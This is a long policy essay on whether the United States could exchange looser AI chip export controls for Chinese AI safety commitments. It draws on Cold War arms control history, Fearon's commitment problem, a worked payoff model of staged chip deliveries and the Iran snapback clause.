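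In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton use Soviet sources to trace a longer change in Soviet military thinking. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day through Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation. Some senior officers therefore concluded, well before Gorbachev took power, that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy their advantage in conventional forces. In 1985 the General Staff secretly drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced it in January 1986, but managed to save only the part that became the INF Treaty.

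According to the same history, the General Staff's plan was partly a way to get rid of the Pershing II, an American missile that Soviet leaders feared could destroy their command posts almost without warning. Gorbachev called the missile "a gun pressed to our temple". But Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's hostility had backfired by hardening the Soviet leadership's position.

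The two explanations are compatible if each accounts for a different part of the outcome. The deployment probably helped bring Moscow back to negotiations, because Moscow badly wanted the missiles removed, but it does not explain the lopsided terms. Those came in 1987, when Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from other disputes and gave up the Oka, a new missile that his generals wanted to keep. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) documents both concessions. An older-style Soviet leader facing the same Pershings might have negotiated for years over equal ceilings.

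### The chip Reagan kept at Reykjavik

Gorbachev had first tried to get more for his concessions. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against missiles, including weapons in space. At Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe if SDI was confined to the laboratory for ten years. The two leaders also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but Reagan refused to accept the limit on SDI.

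The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argues that no conceivable Soviet offer of cuts could justify giving up or delaying a defence that might free both countries from the threat of mutual destruction. This is close to Jake Sullivan's position on chips, since it treats the programme as worth more than anything the other side could promise.

Reagan's defenders can say that he lost little by holding out. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 26 February 1987 that the arms talks were "coming to a dead end", according to notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gromyko suggested separating the SS-20s from the rest, though he called it a step backwards. Moscow did so, and the INF Treaty followed within ten months. Moscow later dropped the SDI condition for long-range weapons too, and the two countries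 signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991. The United States never deployed the space defences Reagan had imagined.

But those cuts came five years after Reykjavik, and the chance to go much further did not return. Reagan could not have known in 1986 that Gorbachev would give way, or even that he would stay in power. Gorbachev's experience also shows the risk of linking issues. He had made every agreement depend on SDI, and when Washington would not compromise, he had to choose between dropping the condition and getting no agreement.

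### Linkage, emigration and trade

Nixon and Kissinger tried linkage in 1969, when they wanted Moscow to help end the Vietnam War before arms talks began. The talks opened that November without that help. Moscow did not let the war block arms control either. In May 1972 American forces mined North Vietnam's main port, where Soviet ships were docked, but Leonid Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later to sign the SALT agreements. Each government wanted the agreements enough to tolerate the other's behaviour elsewhere, much as Beijing kept the Shenzhen meeting after the remote-access rule.

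Trade is a closer parallel to chips, because one side withholds a benefit. In October 1972 the United States promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in a trade agreement. The Soviet Union had just imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration.

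While Congress debated the amendment, quiet pressure had some effect. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters about what the Soviets would do, and Jackson told reporters that he expected 60,000 emigrants a year. Gromyko denied in a letter to Kissinger that Moscow had promised this. Congress also capped the government export bank's new loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, far less than Moscow had hoped for. Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviets refused to put the trade agreement into effect. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975.

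Moscow learned of both the public demand and the small loans within weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. Either would have made the bargain less attractive. Emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted SALT II approved, then collapsed as relations worsened, so it seems to have followed the general relationship more than the law. A law exempting chips from a ban in return for verified safety measures would carry the same risk, because it would make Chinese compliance a public concession to Congress.

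### CoCom and the denial of technology

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is the closest predecessor of the chip controls. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. It was not based on a treaty, and any member could block an exception to the shared control list.

CoCom slowed Soviet technology, particularly in computing. From the late 1960s Soviet engineers copied IBM's machines and stayed years behind. But members did not offer to lift the controls in exchange for arms agreements, and the SALT and INF treaties did not change them. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) explains one reason such an exchange would have been difficult. Allies were much more willing to deny goods of direct military use than to join American attempts to weaken the Soviet economy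 or extract political concessions. In 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law, Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and he withdrew the measure within months.

Members relaxed the controls when their view of a country changed. In the 1980s they let China buy more advanced goods because it was a counterweight to Moscow. In 1990 they began to ease sales to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, provided that those governments kept the goods from the Soviet military and allowed checks on their use. This arrangement comes close to an exchange of technology for verification, but it worked with governments that were leaving the rival bloc and had their own reasons to welcome the checks.

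### What the successes had in common

Washington was willing to give up both Safeguard and the missiles in Europe, and in each case Moscow gained something from the deal that it wanted for its own reasons. The weapons themselves had little in common. Congress hardly wanted Safeguard, while NATO deployed the missiles despite huge protests. Washington was not willing to give up MIRVs or SDI, and by 1976 it was unwilling to give up the cruise missile either. It was willing to give up the ground-launched cruise missile in 1987 because NATO had deployed it under a decision that already provided for negotiations.

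Chip controls look more like the cruise missile in this respect. Many officials and legislators want them whatever Beijing offers, and arguing for them publicly has created supporters who would resist trading them away. Washington has also never said what China could do to end them, whereas NATO announced its deployment and its offer to negotiate at the same time.

The MIRV case suggests that waiting can weaken the stronger side's position and make an agreement harder to verify. A government that expects its lead in AI to last could make the same mistake. It could also make the opposite mistake and push a weak opponent into terms that the opponent will later reject. In the START II treaty of 1993, a nearly bankrupt Russia agreed to scrap its largest missiles, while the United States gave up the MX, a missile that Reagan had defended ten years earlier as a bargaining chip. Woolf points out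 that the treaty never took effect. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, kept the missiles and developed a replacement. Chris McGuire's plan to negotiate once China is 18 to 24 months behind could produce an agreement with the same weakness, because Beijing would have a strong reason to leave it after catching up.

### Where chips differ from missiles

Pershing II missiles threatened Moscow for as long as they stood in West Germany, and the Soviet Union could not remove that threat by building more SS-20s. Chip controls deny China something useful, so China can reduce the harm by making its own accelerators. The controls also benefit a Chinese company, Huawei, while Soviet weapons makers profited at most from the arms race in general.

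Chip sales strengthen China, so the more chips the United States offers to sell, the greater the risk it takes. NATO could offer to cancel every missile it had planned, but the United States cannot safely offer to lift all its chip controls, which limits how much it can ask for in return.

A rival's ability to build a substitute also affects what the two sides can trade later. After the Soviets caught up with MIRVs, each side still had weapons that the other wanted gone, and in START II they agreed to ban MIRVs from land-based missiles. By contrast, export licences will have no bargaining value once China can make enough good chips, and Washington could then get limits on Chinese computing power only by accepting limits of its own.

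## What an exchange of chips for safety commitments would require

Easing chip controls could secure Chinese cooperation on AI safety if Beijing wanted the relief more than it disliked the commitments, and if each government expected the other to keep its word. Neither government has publicly proposed terms. Singer, who opposes any such deal, says Washington rejected one in 2024. Listing what each government could offer is much easier than finding an order of delivery that both would trust.

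### What each side could offer

The first table lists four American concessions, roughly from the most to the least valuable to China.

| American concession | Value to China | Can Washington take it back? | Can Beijing check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser remote access | High for AI developers | Within days, but trained models remain | Yes, by using the service |
| Promise not to tighten | High: China suspended new rare-earth controls in 2025 for a similar pause | At any time | Partly: new rules are public, but deliberately slow licensing is hard to prove |
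| Removal of firms from the Entity List | Medium: the general chip controls would still apply | Quickly, but goods already bought remain | Yes, the list is public |
| Older chips such as the H200 | Low for the government, higher for internet companies | Only chips not yet delivered | Yes, on arrival |

Beijing's complaints give some support to this order. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, writes in Townhall (2026) that the Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met always raised export controls first and remote access next. The table leaves out high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, which would strengthen Chinese production. When China asked for looser controls in the 2025 trade talks, a critic quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) called the idea "a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

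The second table does the same for Chinese commitments.

| Chinese commitment | Value to the United States | What happens if Beijing stops | Can Washington check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Very high | China could finish a secret run before anyone noticed | Only with inspections and a count of chips |
| Inspections | High, because other commitments depend on them | Beijing expels the inspectors, who keep what they learned | Yes: Beijing either admits them or does not |
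| Security for model weights | High | One theft or publication is permanent | Publication is obvious, weak security is not |
| Testing before release | Medium | The next model goes untested | Partly: Americans can retest released models |
| Incident reports | Low, except in a crisis | Washington loses the warnings | Poorly: nobody sees a missing report |

Washington should not concede much on chips in exchange for incident reports. Beijing agreed to a channel for them in September 2026 without any concession on chips, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time already required some form of incident reporting. Testing is worth a larger concession, but RAND warns that a test of how well a model can hack could also help a developer train it to hack.

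The wording of a commitment affects how easily anyone can check it. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets online "with the intent of" helping its companies. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls that pledge unenforceable because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A promise not to publish the weights of any model that passes an agreed threshold on a hacking test would be much easier to check than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

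Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. The seven former US officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six experts from unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, but the more pessimistic group had negotiated with China. Kimmel did not ask the experts whether an offer of chips would improve the odds.

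### The commitment problem

An exchange of chips for safety commitments is unusually hard to enforce. Washington cannot recall chips it has delivered, Beijing can break a safety promise secretly, and the chips give China more computing power, which may increase the danger the agreement is meant to reduce.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains how governments can fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to a fight, even when each understands the other perfectly. Applied to chips, his reasoning runs as follows:

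1. Both governments would gain from the exchange if both kept to it.
2. The chips would make China stronger in AI.
3. A stronger China could demand better terms or ignore its commitments, and no higher authority could stop it.
4. Washington foresees this and refuses, although it would have liked the original bargain.

Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Beijing similarly worries that if it opened its data centres to inspection first, American officials would learn a great deal and could then withhold the chips.

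Fearon also works out when a state that expects to grow weaker would rather fight at once:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rival's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance once it has grown stronger, and c is the weakening state's loss from fighting a war. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and the loss from war is half of what is at stake in one period, the state fights if it expects the rival's chance to rise from 40 percent to more than 45 percent. Washington's alternative to a chip deal is continued competition, which is much less damaging than war, so a smaller shift in power could be enough to make it refuse.

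Governments can often overcome mistrust by dealing with each other repeatedly, because a cheat loses the benefits of later deals. Fearon's exception is a standoff between two gunslingers, where neither can safely turn his back because a single betrayal would be fatal. AI resembles this case only if a short lead could become permanent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites an argument by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman that much of chip policy depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is years away, Washington can survive being cheated once and then stop delivering chips.

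The size of each transfer also matters. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, and Fearon notes that the problem eases when the two sides can trade in small pieces. Washington could sell chips in small batches, but it could not divide the sale of a lithography machine.

Extra computing power would also leave less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In a milder case, the follower's own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed instead of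 13 percent. It then catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 8 months instead of 18.9.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the model does not treat chips as a payment, but it suggests that Washington would need more monitoring with every large shipment. Some commitments would partly offset that need. If both countries also did the same verified safety research during the pause, each would gain more from cooperating, and the agreement in Gan's main example would last 25.5 months.

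### A worked example

Suppose Washington offers China 400,000 H200s in return for one year in which China tests its most capable models before release and keeps the weights of dangerous ones private. The following values are invented and measured in arbitrary points:

- The chips are worth 100 to China, and compliance costs it 60.
- China's compliance is worth 90 to the United States, and the chips cost it 60 in lost lead.

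If both governments keep the bargain, China gains 40 points and the United States gains 30. But each has to allow for the chance that the other will not:

China's expected gain = (chance that relief lasts × 100) − 60

America's expected gain = (chance that China complies × 90) − 60

Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that Washington will withdraw the relief. It expects to gain 10 points, so it accepts. It would refuse if it put the chance above 40 percent. Washington sees a 50 percent chance that China will cheat, so it expects to lose 15 points and refuses. It would accept only if it put the chance below a third. Washington's suspicion is reasonable, because if it shipped all the chips at the start, China would gain 100 points by cheating and only 40 by complying.

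Now suppose the two governments divide the exchange into four quarters. In each quarter China complies first, at a cost of 15 points. Inspectors then report, and Washington ships 100,000 chips, which are worth 25 points to China and cost the United States 15. The inspectors have a 70 percent chance of catching any cheating in a quarter, and Washington stops shipping as soon as they do. If China cheated all year, it could expect to receive:

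0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.43 batches

The United States would then lose about 6.4 points of its lead instead of 60. If Washington reneged on the first installment, Beijing would have wasted 15 points instead of 60.

| | All at once | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| China's expected gain, with a 30% chance of withdrawal | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 15 = 23.5 |
| Highest chance of withdrawal China would accept | 40% | 73% |
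| America's expected gain, with a 50% chance of cheating | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 60 = −15 | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 6.4 = 11.8 |
| Highest chance of cheating America would accept | 33% | 82% |

If the exchange happens in stages, both governments accept it. China also has much less reason to cheat, since it would get about 11 points by cheating all year and 40 by complying. But if inspectors' chance of catching a violation fell below 60 percent, China would do better by cheating in the last quarter.

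The last chip delivery is a problem for Beijing too, because after a full year of Chinese compliance, Washington could save 15 points by withholding it, and Beijing would expect it to. An open-ended exchange would have no known last delivery, but Washington would have to keep adding to China's computing power.

### Stages, rentals and location checks

Washington has some of the tools for staged delivery. The January 2026 rule caps total H200 sales, and the Commerce Department has set a limit for each buyer, so BIS could release these chips in batches tied to inspectors' reports. The defence bill, however, would let Congress review each new licence, so Beijing would have to trust legislators as well as the president.

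AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes limiting exports to chips about as good as China's own and capping their number, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage. The cap is essential because Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. These limits would make sales safer for Washington but less useful in bargaining for safety commitments. A chip barely better than Huawei's is worth little to Beijing, which already turns away better ones.

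Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips. If an American provider cut off a Chinese customer 13 days into a 39-day training run, it would have supplied only a third of the computing. The customer could save its progress and continue on other chips, but it would have to find them. A provider can also see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, which helps it notice a large training run. The November 2026 rule gives Washington a way to license this access. But Beijing may not value a service that Washington can end so easily.

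In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Brazil had gone to China, but it could not distinguish between Chinese data centres without trusted servers nearby, which Beijing would have to allow.

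The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because officials could concentrate on smuggling. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that tracking all AI chips early would make secret data centres less likely. But a chip's location does not reveal whether its owner is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Inspectors would need other devices for that. An interview by Rodriguez and Cox lists several that engineers still have to build or prove, including kits that would restrict existing chips to inference, and auditing tools that protect commercial secrets.

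The two countries could develop such tools together before agreeing to any exchange. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to monitor nuclear tests. Each government is also more likely to trust a device that its own engineers helped design.

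### Snapback and the Iran nuclear deal

The best-known snapback clause comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The relief began in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed Iran's first steps, which included sending most of its enriched uranium abroad. If a participant later reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to continue it, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions.

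The snapback clause protected the countries that gave sanctions relief, but not Iran. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the deal "barely made it two years". Iran began to exceed the deal's limits about a year after Trump left. When Washington tried to trigger the clause in 2020, most of the Security Council held that the United States had lost that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

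A clause allowing Washington to reimpose chip controls would give it little new power, because BIS can already restore a licence requirement overnight. Beijing would gain more from a clause that restricted Washington, for example by letting it reimpose controls only after inspectors had found a breach. The clause could also release China from its commitments if Washington reimposed controls without such a finding. A president could still ignore these terms, as Trump did with Iran, but he would immediately lose China's compliance.

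Snapback would also need someone to decide what counts as a breach. The Iran deal relied on an agency with decades of experience measuring nuclear material, and no equivalent agency exists for AI. Even a prompt and fair decision would not bring back delivered chips, just as restoring sanctions did not erase what Iran had learned about enrichment.

### Proposals and objections

Sebastian Mallaby has made the clearest proposal for an exchange, in which Washington would loosen chip controls in return for model reviews and unpublished weights. He told The Wire China that one Chinese chief executive was unsure how much longer the company could keep publishing its weights. Mallaby also expects Beijing to restrict a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos for domestic reasons. This makes a deal easier to reach, but Washington might loosen controls in return for something China would do anyway.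 Mallaby answers that Beijing could restrict such a model at home and still let companies publish it abroad, where it would mainly threaten Western computer systems. That suggests a narrower deal, in which Washington would loosen controls only in return for a ban that also covered publication abroad.

Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School doubts Mallaby's comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He told Mallaby that a bomb looks different from a power station, but the same AI model can have harmless and harmful uses, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty forbids. They could partly avoid this problem by classifying models by their test results, though developers might then train models to do badly on the tests.

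AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a much larger bargain called Plan A. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. China would benefit because it is losing the race and the deal would enforce a tie. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years away and that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The project calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

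Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Regular chip deliveries would give Beijing a reason to stay, because it would lose the next batch if it left. But they would also speed up the shift in power that Friedman worries about. Kimmel doubts that Beijing would accept so much transparency, and thinks it may see Plan A as a covert way to contain China.

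McGuire says that any agreement meaningfully limiting Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably not keep it. This is a serious objection to a cap on training, at least until inspectors have better tools. It does not apply to a ban on publishing weights, since anyone can see when a company publishes them. But one violation could give criminals permanent access to a dangerous model, and Washington could respond only by withholding later chips.

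Several critics think chips are the wrong thing to offer in exchange for safety commitments. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a Chatham House comment on Wired-Gov, argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the dialogue and limiting it to exchanging technical practices. RAND describes a precedent for cooperating without a trade. During the Cold War, Washington shared with Moscow technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches, because a safer Soviet arsenal also protected Americans.

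Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now suggests that the United States regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He thinks slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Under this plan, Washington would not have to hand over any chips, but it would have to accept limits before Beijing had agreed to anything.
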